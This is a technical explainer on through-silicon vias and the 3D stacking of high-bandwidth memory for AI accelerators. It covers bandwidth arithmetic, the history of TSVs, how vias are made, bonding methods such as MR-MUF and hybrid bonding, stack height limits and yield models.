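# Through-silicon vias and the 3D stacking behind high-bandwidth memory

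## What a through-silicon via is, and why AI memory is stacked

A through-silicon via (TSV) is an insulated, metal-filled hole that carries signals or power through a silicon chip from one face to the other. Chipmakers use TSVs to connect stacked chips. The best-known example is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in almost every leading AI accelerator, the hardware companies use to train and run AI models. The main manufacturers of HBM are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

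The memory chips are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. Factories make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut it into pieces called dies.

### The demand for bandwidth

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training sets. They take up far too much room to stay on the processor die, so the processor has to fetch them from memory. It does this constantly, because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in a model that uses all its weights every token requires a full reading of them. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, which means moving 140 gigabytes for every token. The ceiling on speed for a single user follows by division, as *AI Hardware Accelerators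 for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so the ceiling is about 24 tokens per second. (The weights would not fit on one H100. If they were spread over several, the same calculation would use the combined bandwidth.) Ordinary memory chips soldered to a circuit board provide much less bandwidth. O'Connor (2014), in *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*, gives 336 GB/s for the fastest graphics card of the day, which had twelve such chips and 384 data connections. That would allow 2.4 tokens per second. Board-mounted memory has since improved, reaching about 1,800 GB/s in NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, but eight stacks of the current HBM4 generation supply more than 16,000 GB/s.

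Operators ease the limit by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can serve all of them. Real machines also fall well short of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, with a single user and models of 7 to 8 billion weights, NVIDIA's L4, a small card with 300 GB/s, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured 32% on four H100s running a 70-billion-weight model for 32 users. They attribute this to overheads such as the time it takes to launch each small piece of work, and found that an H100 reached full bandwidth only when it read more than about a gigabyte at once. So a processor with twice the bandwidth will not always be twice as fast. The pressure on memory is still growing because computing speed has improved faster than bandwidth (*Challenges and Research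 Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026).

### From the base die to the processor

Before TSVs, chipmakers usually connected stacked dies with wire bonds, fine wires looped from pads at the die's edge down to the package. A TSV goes through the body of the die, so the connections don't have to be at the edge. In chipmaking, "via" also has an older and more common meaning, a small vertical plug that joins one layer to the next in the several layers of metal wiring above every chip's transistors. A TSV instead passes through the silicon beneath the wiring, typically a depth of some tens of micrometres.

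The base die sits at the bottom of an HBM stack and holds the control and interface circuits. Between 4 and 16 DRAM dies sit on top of it. Microbumps, which are tiny solder joints, connect each die to the one below, and the TSVs line up with them to form continuous vertical columns. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied the HBM2 generation in the laboratory. In that generation, the TSVs run in a stripe down the middle of each die. When the processor requests data, a DRAM die copies a whole row of cells into a buffer and sends the requested part across its wiring to the stripe. The data then travels down the TSVs to the base die, which sends it to the processor.

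ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an annual chip-design conference, lists over 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 microbumps under the base die for SK hynix's HBM4, in a part measuring 12.8 by 11 millimetres and 0.775 millimetres high. Only 2,048 of those connections carry data. Many of the others supply power, and some carry the separate commands, addresses and clocks that each group of data lines needs. By O'Connor's count, a channel of 128 data lines in the first HBM standard required 193 microbumps, not counting those for power.

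The memory stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a wiring layer usually made of silicon. Its fine lines connect the two. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging and reserve "3D" for dies stacked on top of one another. An AI accelerator with HBM uses both, since its memory dies are stacked in 3D and the stack sits beside the processor in a 2.5D package.

Wires between side-by-side dies have to cross the edge of the die, so their number grows with its perimeter, whereas vertical connections can cover the whole surface. Doubling the sides of a square die doubles its perimeter but quadruples its area. This is the case for putting DRAM directly on top of the processor. Liu, Crawford and colleagues (2026) simulated this design in *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference*, because there was no such AI chip on the general market to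 test, and found the extra bandwidth hard to use. In a 2.5D design, many memory banks share a few data paths, so when one bank is busy, another can use the path. When every bank has its own path, that path sits idle while the bank is busy.

### The bandwidth of a stack

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, published HBM4 in April 2025 JEDEC specified 2,048 connections at up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s):

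2,048 × 8 Gb/s = 16,384 Gb/s = 2,048 GB/s

| Generation | Data connections | Gb/s per connection | GB/s per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HBM | 1,024 | 1–2 | 128–256 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 8 | 1,024 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |

Published figures sometimes differ from these. SK hynix's slide at Hot Chips listed 717 GB/s for HBM3, while most sources list 819 GB/s. The higher number is the maximum in the standard, which JEDEC announced in January 2022 with speeds of up to 6.4 Gb/s per connection. The lower one equals 5.6 Gb/s per connection and is probably the speed of particular parts. NVIDIA ran the H100's memory even more slowly, at 3,350 GB/s over five stacks, which is 670 GB/s per stack or about 5.2 Gb/s per connection. Some figures for HBM3E are higher instead, such as the 1,280 GB/s that Adiletta and colleagues give for a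 fast stack.

For a decade, HBM gained bandwidth by running the same 1,024 connections faster. HBM4 is the first generation to widen the interface, and its connections already run faster than the 7 Gb/s of the board-mounted chips in O'Connor's comparison. People often call HBM "wide and slow", where "slow" only means slower than board-mounted memory of the same period.

### Why a wide connection saves energy

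Each time a wire switches between 0 and 1, the circuit driving it has to charge or discharge it, and a longer wire holds more charge. In measurements by Olgun and colleagues, chips drew 29.4% more power when every line of one internal data bus switched constantly than when the lines held still. Using twice as many wires at half the speed does not reduce this power, since the same number of bits still has to travel. A very fast signal blurs over several centimetres of circuit board, and both ends need extra circuits to sharpen it, recover its timing and pack many slow streams into one fast one. Over a few millimetres of interposer, at a moderate speed, a designer can save power by leaving out most of these circuits and lowering the voltage; HBM3 signals, for example, swing by only 0.4 volts.

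O'Connor put the energy use of the first HBM at 6 to 7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, compared with 18 to 22 for the GDDR5 memory on graphics cards. At 1,000 GB/s, HBM would draw roughly 52 watts and GDDR5 roughly 160. Eight HBM4 stacks would need about 2,600 watts if they used as much energy per bit as GDDR5. Even HBM uses a lot of power. Olgun and colleagues measured up to 248 watts of memory power on NVIDIA's H200, about 35% of the processor's 700-watt budget.

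The SPHBM4 standard, which JEDEC published in July 2026, makes the opposite trade. It keeps the DRAM dies of HBM4 but replaces the base die. It cuts the data connections to 512 and makes each four times as fast, so the bandwidth stays the same and the stack can sit on an ordinary organic substrate, the resin-based board inside most chip packages. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) expects lower system cost but more delay and higher power use.

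Moving data through the TSVs also takes energy. Adiletta and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute 74% of HBM's energy in steady reading to moving data inside the stack and only 14% to the interface with the processor. In their model, a taller stack adds capacity but also increases the energy needed to move a bit through all its layers. Each layer takes about 0.15 picojoules per bit, so crossing sixteen takes about 2.4 picojoules.

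Without TSVs, such a wide interface would be impractical. SK hynix's HBM4 part has a perimeter of 47.6 millimetres. Fitting its 16,148 connections along the perimeter would require one every 3 micrometres, but wire bonds need a few tens of micrometres each. Even the 2,048 data lines would have only 23 micrometres each. The same connections can sit more than 90 micrometres apart when spread evenly over the underside.

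### From Shockley's pits to the first HBM

The idea of making holes through a wafer is much older than that of stacking chips. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, filed *Semiconductive wafer and method of making the same* in October 1958. He proposed leaving a wafer in acid, which eats fastest along flaws in the crystal and produces "deep pits" that eventually join into holes, as little as a few micrometres apart. Shockley wanted to use the holes to build transistors. Treating their walls with impurities could leave a very short, narrow channel of silicon between neighbouring holes, which suits high-frequency devices.

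In *Methods of making thru-connections in semiconductor wafers*, filed in December 1964, Merlin Smith and Emanuel Stern of IBM wrote that wiring could take up more than half of a wafer's surface. In an array of about 200 circuit elements, power and ground lines caused roughly 2,000 crossings, half the total. They proposed moving those lines to the other face of the wafer and connecting them through holes. They made the walls of the holes conductive by adding a high concentration of impurities to the silicon. Earlier through-connections had required impurities to spread all the way through the wafer, which could take more than 36 hours.

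Most of the industry credited Smith and Stern with the invention until 2010, when Lau argued in *Who Invented the Through Silicon Via (TSV) and When?* that the credit belonged to Shockley, who had filed six years earlier. Shockley described the holes first, but Smith and Stern seem to have the better claim because a TSV is a connection from one face of the silicon to the other, which is what they set out to make. Neither patent describes a modern TSV, which has an insulating lining and a metal core, and neither was about stacking chips.

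Stacking followed in Japan in the 1980s. Hitachi filed a patent in 1983, Fujitsu described a stack of chips joined by TSVs in 1986, and Mitsumasa Koyanagi of Tohoku University built a chip by bonding wafers with TSVs in 1989. Making the holes cheaply and filling them evenly took longer. One patented approach, *Method for fabricating via connectors through semiconductor wafers*, used a laser to drill the holes and then pumped plating solution through them to deposit the metal. Two advances of the 1990s were better suited to mass production. The German company Bosch developed a plasma process that etches deep, straight-sided holes across a whole wafer at once, and chipmakers learned to fill fine features with copper by electroplating. By 2006, Andry, Tsang and colleagues at IBM had a method that fitted the standard way of making logic chips, described in *A CMOS-compatible Process for Fabricating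 Electrical Through-vias in Silicon*.

Camera chips were among the first products with TSVs made in volume. In 2007 and 2008, Toshiba, Aptina and STMicroelectronics sold image sensors that used TSVs instead of wire bonds, bringing the connections out at the back of the chip. Memory came next, with a stack of four DRAM dies that the Japanese firm Elpida developed in 2009 and released in 2011.

That same year Micron and Samsung announced the Hybrid Memory Cube, which was HBM's main rival for a time. Like HBM, it had DRAM dies stacked on a logic die and connected by TSVs, but it communicated with the processor over a few very fast links, each running at 10 Gb/s or more, so it didn't need an interposer. It had few buyers, and Micron dropped it in 2018.

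AMD started work on HBM in 2008 and brought in SK hynix as its memory partner. JEDEC adopted the first HBM standard, *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM*, in October 2013, and SK hynix made the first chip the same year. The first products on sale with HBM were AMD's Fiji graphics processors of 2015, each with four stacks on an interposer from the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC.

By then, UMC's larger neighbour TSMC had been making interposers for several years. Its CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) family of 2.5D packages began with programmable logic chips. Xilinx's Virtex-7 2000T of 2011 placed four logic dies side by side, without HBM. In 2016, NVIDIA used CoWoS to combine a processor with HBM2 in the Tesla P100.

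## How the vias are made and the dies joined

Copper electroplating and Bosch's plasma etch made TSVs practical in the 1990s and are still the core of the process. Most of the other steps keep the copper out of the silicon or clear a path for it. *Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuit (3D IC) Key Technology* (Shen and Chen, 2017) reviews the sequence and includes the example of a via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep, an aspect ratio (depth divided by width) of 10:1.

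### From hole to via

The hole starts out blind, meaning it stops partway through a wafer about 775 micrometres thick. The Bosch process etches it by alternating between two gases. The first etches the silicon, and the second coats the inside of the hole with a protective film. Ions fired straight down then strip the film from the floor but leave it on the walls, so the next burst of etching deepens the hole but barely widens it. At 5 to 10 micrometres a minute, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes 5 to 10 minutes. Each cycle leaves a small ripple in the wall. If the ripples are too deep, later coatings miss patches, which can cause electrical leakage or gaps in the copper.

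Manufacturers next line the hole with an insulator, usually silicon dioxide, to keep current from leaking from the copper into the silicon. They then add a thin barrier of titanium, tantalum or one of their nitrides to block copper atoms, which diffuse easily through hot silicon and its oxide. Copper that reaches the transistors or memory cells makes them leak charge. The last coating is a copper seed layer, which carries the current for electroplating.

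Manufacturers usually deposit the barrier and seed by sputtering, in which metal atoms arrive from above, so the lower walls of a deep hole receive few of them. According to Shen and Chen, coverage becomes poor at an aspect ratio of about 10:1, which is the ratio of the 5-by-50 via. A via half as wide would have a ratio of 20:1 and need a slower method that builds up the coating one atomic layer at a time. Thinner dies allow narrower vias without raising the ratio, so a 3-micrometre via through a 30-micrometre die is still 10:1. The seed also degrades with age. In one test, vias plated ten days after seeding developed voids near the top.

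In simple electroplating, copper grows fastest at the mouth of the hole, which can close and leave a void inside. The plating bath therefore contains a suppressor that slows growth on the flat surface, an accelerator that diffuses quickly to the bottom, and a leveller that slows growth at the rim. With a similar approach, one group filled vias 8 micrometres wide and 56 deep in 20 minutes without voids. Dense and sparse areas of a wafer also draw different currents and so fill unevenly, according to An and Zhao (2026) in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, an article from the toolmaker Applied Materials. A solid copper via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep has a resistance of only about 0.04 ohms, but a void can break the connection.

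Polishing then removes the surplus copper from the surface, and a second polish removes the barrier and stops at the insulator. Polishing for too long leaves a dish-shaped hollow in the copper, and the next layer may fail to make contact with the copper there.

### Before, between or after

Chipmakers can make vias at three points in the manufacturing process. In a via-first process, they make the vias before the transistors. Making transistors requires temperatures of around 1,000 °C, which rules out copper, so they usually fill these vias with a form of silicon that conducts much less well. In a via-last process, they make the vias after the wiring, working from the front or the back of the wafer. This suits camera chips, whose vias are wide and shallow, but each hole has to reach a particular piece of metal inside a finished chip, and the via's coatings have to be applied at temperatures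 the circuits can withstand.

HBM uses via-middle, in which the vias are made after the transistors and before the wiring. The copper is therefore not exposed to the hottest steps, and the first layer of wiring can connect directly to the top of the via. According to ServeTheHome, the process SK hynix presented at Hot Chips 2026 follows this order, with copper fill followed by wiring, thinning and work on the back of the wafer.

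At this stage the via still ends deep inside the silicon. Manufacturers glue the wafer face down to a stiff carrier and grind away more than 90% of its thickness. The grinder usually stops a few micrometres short of the copper, because grinding into it would smear copper over silicon that has no barrier. An etch that removes silicon but not the liner then exposes the tips of the vias. A new insulating layer covers the back, and a final polish uncovers the tips so that bumps or pads can go on top.

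A die this thin cracks easily and bends under the stress of its own wiring. An and Zhao say an HBM die is roughly 1/25 as thick as conventional DRAM. If they are comparing it with a full-thickness wafer, the die is about 31 micrometres thick. Applied Materials sells a machine that counteracts the bending by depositing stressed films.

### Copper that swells

Copper expands by about 17 parts per million for each degree Celsius, compared with 2.6 for silicon. A 50-micrometre column of copper heated from room temperature to 400 °C would lengthen by about 0.31 micrometres and the silicon around it by only 0.05, so the copper would protrude about 0.26 micrometres above the surface. The silicon also keeps the copper from widening, and the resulting pressure would push out still more of it. The bulge can crack the insulator or peel it away. In the tests Shen and Chen describe, vias of 5 by 50 micrometres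 began to protrude at 350 °C and bulged visibly at 450 °C.

A drawback of via-middle is that the wiring steps reheat the copper to between 300 and 400 °C, which can make it bulge. Manufacturers therefore anneal (heat) the wafer beforehand so that the copper deforms early, then polish off the bulge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the protrusion of through-silicon vias in dual annealing-CMP processes*, did this twice on vias 55 micrometres deep. The average protrusion was 7.6 nanometres with one-hour anneals at 350 °C and 13.2 nanometres with 20-hour anneals at 250 °C, and they recommend the shorter, hotter treatment.

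The stress is worse when vias are close together. In the simulations of *The Effect of Pitch Distance on the Statistics and Morphology* (2020), the stress fields of closely spaced vias overlapped, and more copper deformed. According to *Effect of Pulse Current and Pre-annealing on Thermal Extrusion of Cu*, the stress also slows nearby transistors, so designers leave a "keep-out zone" around each via. This zone adds to the silicon area each via takes up.

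### Three ways to join the dies

In thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), a film of solid resin covers the bumps before stacking. A heated tool presses each die onto the one below. The solder melts, and the film softens, fills the gap and hardens. According to TrendForce (2024), Samsung and Micron use this method.

SK hynix uses mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF). It stacks the dies, melts the bumps between them to make the joints, and then fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy that hardens. SK hynix says this makes the stack more durable and better at shedding heat. Melting many joints in one pass saves time, but it is hard to get the liquid into every part of a very narrow gap without trapping air.

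Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder. The surface of each die is a layer of insulator with copper pads set into it. After the surfaces are polished and treated with plasma, a machine places one die on the other at room temperature, and the insulators stick on contact. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), the polished surface can vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom, and the copper has to sit a few nanometres lower. An anneal at 200 to 300 °C then makes the pads swell until they touch and fuse. This expansion causes trouble in the vias but is useful here, because copper one micrometre thick rises nearly 4 nanometres more than the oxide around it when heated by 230 °C. A speck of dust less than a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart over many pads.

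| | TC-NCF | MR-MUF | Hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Solder, under pressure | Solder, by reflow | Copper to copper |
| Filling | Resin film | Liquid epoxy | None |
| Pitch | About 40 µm in older stacks | 18 µm at the finest, by SK hynix's account | 6–9 µm in current logic chips |
| Gap between dies | About 13 µm in microbump tests | About 13 µm in microbump tests | About 1.3 µm |
| Thermal resistance of the joint | 35% below MR-MUF | Highest | Lowest |
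| Warped dies | More sensitive, by SK hynix's account | Less sensitive | Needs almost perfect flatness |

The gaps come from test wafers with a 40-micrometre bump pitch. *Thermal Issues Related to Hybrid Bonding of 3D-Stacked High Bandwidth Memory* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares these wafers with hybrid-bonded ones. The ranking of thermal resistance comes from Chip Scale Review (2024).

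That ranking is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's test results. Moon, Kim and colleagues, engineers at the company, built stacks of eight dies and found that the hottest memory die ran 14 °C cooler with MR-MUF than with TC-NCF. Yet an SK hynix slide at Hot Chips, as reported by ServeTheHome, showed higher thermal resistance for MR-MUF. The results probably differ because the slide compares the joints, while the engineers compared working stacks, where the filling material and the number of bumps also affect the temperature. The working stacks are the better guide to how hot the memory gets, although SK hynix has an interest in favoring the method it chose.

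The advantage with warped dies can also change. When SK hynix went from 8 to 12 dies in HBM3, the dies became 40% thinner and the gap 13% narrower, and its engineers found it hard to control the chips and apply their original process.

### The height limit

An HBM stack can't be much taller than the processor next to it, because the two usually share a cooler. JEDEC limited the height to 720 micrometres through HBM3E and raised it to 775 for HBM4. A rough budget shows what the change was worth. A stack with 16 layers of DRAM has 17 dies, counting the base die, and 16 gaps. If all the dies are equally thick:

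thickness per die = (height limit − layers × gap) ÷ (layers + 1)

With 13-micrometre gaps and the new limit, this gives (775 − 208) ÷ 17, or about 33 micrometres.

| DRAM layers | Height limit | Die thickness with 13 µm gaps (microbumps) | Die thickness with 1.3 µm gaps (hybrid bonding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 720 µm | 43 µm | 54 µm |
| 16 | 720 µm | 30 µm | 41 µm |
| 16 | 775 µm | 33 µm | 44 µm |
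| 20 | 775 µm | 25 µm | 36 µm |
| 20 | 900 µm | 30 µm | 42 µm |

Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* quotes a packaging specialist who says current dies are 30 to 50 micrometres thick. Under the old limit of 720 micrometres, 16 layers would have needed dies at the very bottom of that range, and the article treats them as impossible without hybrid bonding. This seems too strong, because SK hynix developed a 16-layer HBM3E, for which it roughly halved the die thickness, gap and bump pitch, according to ServeTheHome. With 36-micrometre dies and 6.5-micrometre gaps, 16 layers fit under the old limit. So the extra 55 micrometres in the new limit probably made 16 layers easier and cheaper to build, without being strictly necessary.

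JEDEC's members evidently settled on the HBM4 thickness of 775 micrometres in 2024, and it became official in 2025. TweakTown's *JEDEC chills on next-gen HBM4 thickness* reported the figure before NVIDIA's H200 had shipped, which points to early 2024, and TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) confirms it for the standard published in April 2025. Tom's Hardware dates the change to January 2026. That date may come from the Semiconductor Engineering article it cites, which refers to a revision "at the beginning of this year" but is undated in the copy in circulation.

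Sources also disagree about the bump pitch of HBM4. Semiconductor Engineering gives it as 10 micrometres, a number Tom's Hardware repeats. But SK hynix said at Hot Chips that hybrid bonding allows a pitch below 18 micrometres, which isn't possible with MR-MUF. Since SK hynix makes its HBM4 with MR-MUF, its pitch can't be 10. Evidence from another kind of package also makes 10 unlikely. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Intel's packages, bumps closer than 25 micrometres contain so little solder that short circuits and broken joints become much more likely. HBM4 also doesn't need such a fine pitch to fit its connections. At 18 micrometres, all 16,148 bumps under SK hynix's base die would fit in about 5 square millimetres, less than 4% of the area. The 10-micrometre figure looks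 more like a rough limit for solder in general than a measurement of HBM4. Semiconductor Engineering's argument still holds, since a coarser pitch gives manufacturers even less reason to pay for hybrid bonding.

### The case for hybrid bonding, and the reply

Lee Kang-wook, who heads package development at SK hynix, calls hybrid bonding essential from 20 layers up, according to TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026). At that layer count, the height budget would leave each die only 25 micrometres thick if the gaps were 13 micrometres. Halving the gaps would allow 31 micrometres, so a 20-layer stack with microbumps is possible in theory, but SK hynix would have to fill twenty very narrow gaps and handle dies about as thin as is practical. Hybrid bonding would allow 36 micrometres per die.

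Hybrid bonding's thin joints also conduct heat better than microbump joints. The cooler sits on top of the stack, so much of the base die's heat has to cross every joint. Lee and colleagues cite thermal resistances of 4.2 mm²·K/W for a microbump layer and 1.2 mm²·K/W for a hybrid bond. If 20 watts spread evenly over a base die the size of SK hynix's and rise through 16 joints, the joints make the base die about 9.5 °C hotter with microbumps and 2.7 °C hotter with hybrid bonding. These are rough estimates, because real stacks have hot spots and lose some heat through other routes.

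It is less certain how much of the benefit reaches the finished product. SK hynix claims 35% lower thermal resistance, according to Digital Citizen's *SK Hynix Details Next Generation HBM Packaging With Hybrid Bonding*. Samsung's tests, which Ahmad and colleagues describe, put the reduction at about 19% for the stack alone. In a package with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, however, the total thermal resistance of the memory fell by only 3.5% with air cooling and 7.7% with liquid. Much of the resistance is in the cooler and the material that connects it to the package, which hybrid bonding does not change. Hybrid bonding is a difficult process, and Samsung estimates that it would allow only about 4% more package power at the same temperature.

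The process is also expensive. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Completes 12-High Hybrid Bonding HBM Validation* (2026) puts the price of one production system at about $15 million. HBM makers have to bond dies one at a time to use only those that have passed their tests. Joining whole wafers would be faster but would build every faulty die into a stack. Tom's Hardware quotes about 1,600 placements an hour for one such system, enough for no more than 100 stacks of 16 layers. One bad bond can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. Testing is harder too, because a probe can scratch the pads or shed particles. The manufacturer UMC polishes the surface again after testing.

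Manufacturers have cheaper ways to get some of the benefits of hybrid bonding. TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026) reports that JEDEC's members have discussed a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks, partly because processors are about to get thicker. At 900 micrometres, 20 layers with ordinary microbumps would need dies of about 30 micrometres, the same as 16 layers under the old limit. To improve cooling, SK hynix has developed iHBM, which puts a piece of heat-conducting, electrically insulating material at the hottest part of the base die. SK hynix claims more than 30% lower thermal resistance, and Vietnam Investment Review's *SK hynix launches iHBM integrated cooling solution for next-generation AI memory chips* says that it works with the existing MR-MUF process. Only hybrid bonding makes a finer pitch possible, but current HBM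 does not depend on that.

The companies are preparing for hybrid bonding but delaying its adoption. SK hynix ordered its first production system for hybrid bonding in March 2026. By April, it had validated a 12-layer stack made with the method and was working on the yield. In August, The Financial News reported that SK hynix's 12-layer HBM4 was in mass production and its 16-layer version was in qualification with customers, while the company presented hybrid bonding for stacks of more than 20 layers. Samsung is testing machines from several suppliers and may use the method in part of its 16-layer HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, but no earlier. Micron's timetable is less clear, but it is building a $7 billion HBM packaging plant in Singapore that should start production around 2027. Tom's Hardware expects hybrid bonding to reach HBM between about 2027 and the end of the decade. If JEDEC raises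 its limit, the later end of that range will be more likely.

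## Why yield limits the height of stacks and the size of packages

A taller stack has thinner dies and more joints, so more can go wrong during manufacturing. Yield is the share of manufactured units that work to specification, but in HBM production the word can refer to four different losses. It is often unclear which loss a published figure measures, even though some failures cost far more than others.

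| Loss | What goes wrong | What the manufacturer throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Bad DRAM dies | A die fails its tests before stacking | One die |
| Failed vias | A TSV is broken or leaks current | One die, or a whole stack if the fault appears late |
| Failed joining | A joint or the filling between dies is faulty | A stack, including its good dies |
| Failed packaging | A fault appears after the stacks join the processor | A processor and all its memory |

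In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) argue that HBM makers lose more yield to bad dies than to bad stacking. A die with no broken parts can still fail, because it has to run at full speed in a hot stack, on power that arrives through the dies below. In HBM3E, SK hynix spread the power TSVs across the whole die instead of keeping them in two banks. This change allowed almost six times as many power TSVs and cut the voltage lost on one supply line by up to 75%.

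### Multiplying the layers

If each layer succeeds independently with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability:

stack yield = yⁿ

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate per layer from the yield of the whole stack. If 70% of 12-layer stacks work, the rate per layer is the twelfth root of 0.70, or about 97%. Small improvements in this rate raise the stack's yield considerably. Going from 97% to 99% adds about 19 percentage points to the yield of a 12-layer stack, while cutting the stack to 8 layers at 97% adds only about 9.

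But real layers do not fail independently. Faults that cluster in a few stacks do less damage than the formula predicts. Suppose one machine achieves 99% per layer and another 95%. Their 12-layer yields are 89% and 54%, which average 71%, while the formula gives 69% for their average per-layer yield of 97%. Other effects lower the yield of tall stacks. Patel and colleagues point out that slight unevenness may be acceptable over a few layers but can add up to an unacceptable amount higher in the stack. The thinner dies in tall stacks also warp or break more easily. A company that achieves 99% per layer with 8 layers should probably expect less per layer with 16.

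Some steps happen once per stack instead of once per layer. SK hynix's MR-MUF process, for example, fills the whole stack at once, so one bad fill can ruin a stack of any height. A per-layer yield calculated from an overall yield of 70% would then wrongly count losses from these steps as layer losses. Manufacturers also repair some faults and improve their processes over time, so a mature 12-layer product can have a higher yield than a new 8-layer one.

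### Twenty thousand vias

The same arithmetic applies to vias, with much larger numbers. SK hynix lists over 20,000 TSVs for its HBM4. If each of 20,000 vias has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the share of parts with at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The risk is greater if 20,000 is the number of vias in a single die. A 12-layer stack would then have 240,000 vias across the base die and 11 of the DRAM dies, since the top die needs none. About 21% of stacks would have a fault.

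Many of these faults are harmless because power vias work in parallel, so losing one makes little difference. A broken signal via is more serious, so designers add spares. When a test finds a break, switches in the dies send the signal through a spare via. DRAM makers use spare rows and columns of memory cells in much the same way. *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes between dedicated redundancy, where every connection has its own spare, and shared redundancy, where a group of connections shares a smaller pool of spares. Sharing needs fewer spares and works well against isolated faults. If every 20 vias share one spare, a group fails only when at least two of its 21 vias fail. For 20,000 vias, that cuts the risk from 2% to about one in 5 million.

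### Sorting good dies from bad

Spare vias can't make every faulty die usable, so manufacturers also test dies before stacking and use only those that pass, called known-good dies. If 90% of the dies on a wafer work and a manufacturer stacks them without sorting, only 28% of 12-layer stacks will consist entirely of working dies. If it sorts them first, it discards only the faulty 10%. The tests have to be very accurate, because if 1% of the dies that pass are actually faulty, 11% of 12-layer stacks will contain at least one.

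SK hynix tests again after stacking. ServeTheHome describes this "known-good stacked die" step, which keeps faulty stacks off an expensive interposer. Without it, losses would also multiply across the stacks in a package. If 69% of stacks worked, only about 5% of eight-stack packages would have eight good ones.

Bonding whole wafers is faster and more accurate than placing sorted dies one at a time, because a machine aligns all the dies at once. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers have reached a pitch of 0.2 micrometres with whole wafers, compared with 1 micrometre for single dies. But the dies on both wafers must be the same size, and if 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 81% of the pairs will. That may be acceptable for two layers, but at 12 layers the share of working stacks falls to 28%, the same as for stacking unsorted dies.

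### Testing and hybrid bonding

A small mark from a test probe does little harm to a microbump, because the solder melts afterwards. Hybrid bonding lacks this tolerance for scratches or particles from the probe. According to Chen and Gupta, a particle one micrometre thick can leave a void hundreds of micrometres wide. A void 200 micrometres across would cover about 100 pads at an 18-micrometre pitch and more than 30,000 at a 1-micrometre pitch.

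Polishing the die again after the test, as UMC does, removes the damage but adds a step. Semiconductor Engineering also notes that chip factories usually send finished parts to outside companies for testing, so a factory that builds stacks itself may need its own equipment to test the dies before bonding them. As a compromise, some companies are considering hybrid-bonding DRAM dies in pairs, face to face, and stacking the pairs with microbumps. If they test each pair before stacking, a bad bond will ruin two dies instead of a whole stack.

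YAP+ is a model that predicts the yield of a hybrid bond from the properties of the process and the layout of the pads. It includes three types of failure:

- **Misalignment.** The pads overlap too little, or the copper comes too close to a neighbouring pad.
- **Copper height.** The copper sits too low to meet during the anneal, or so high that it forces the insulators apart. Rough surfaces and dense copper make the second problem worse.
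- **Particles.** Dust leaves voids between the surfaces.

Chen and Gupta treat the three as independent and multiply their yields. The particle yield is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the average number of fatal particles per die. They assume 0.1 particles per square centimetre, which already requires a very clean room. If every particle were fatal, a die of one square centimetre would have a yield of e^(−0.1), or about 90%. With a tenth as many particles, the yield would be 99%.

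To check the model, they wrote a simulator that assigns random particles, misalignments and copper heights to virtual wafers and counts the surviving dies. The two agreed closely over 300 sets of parameters, and the model took seconds while the simulator took an hour or two. This agreement is good evidence that the model's mathematical shortcuts work, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict a factory's yield, because the simulator makes many of the same physical assumptions.

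Particles harmed whole wafers more than single dies. Two wafers bond from the centre outwards, and a particle between them leaves a tail of voids that can be several millimetres long. Single dies rarely develop such tails. With a tenfold cleaner process, the particle yield rose to about 99% for both whole wafers and single dies. Reducing the pitch from 1 to 0.3 micrometres made misalignment and uneven copper matter more and hurt single dies most.

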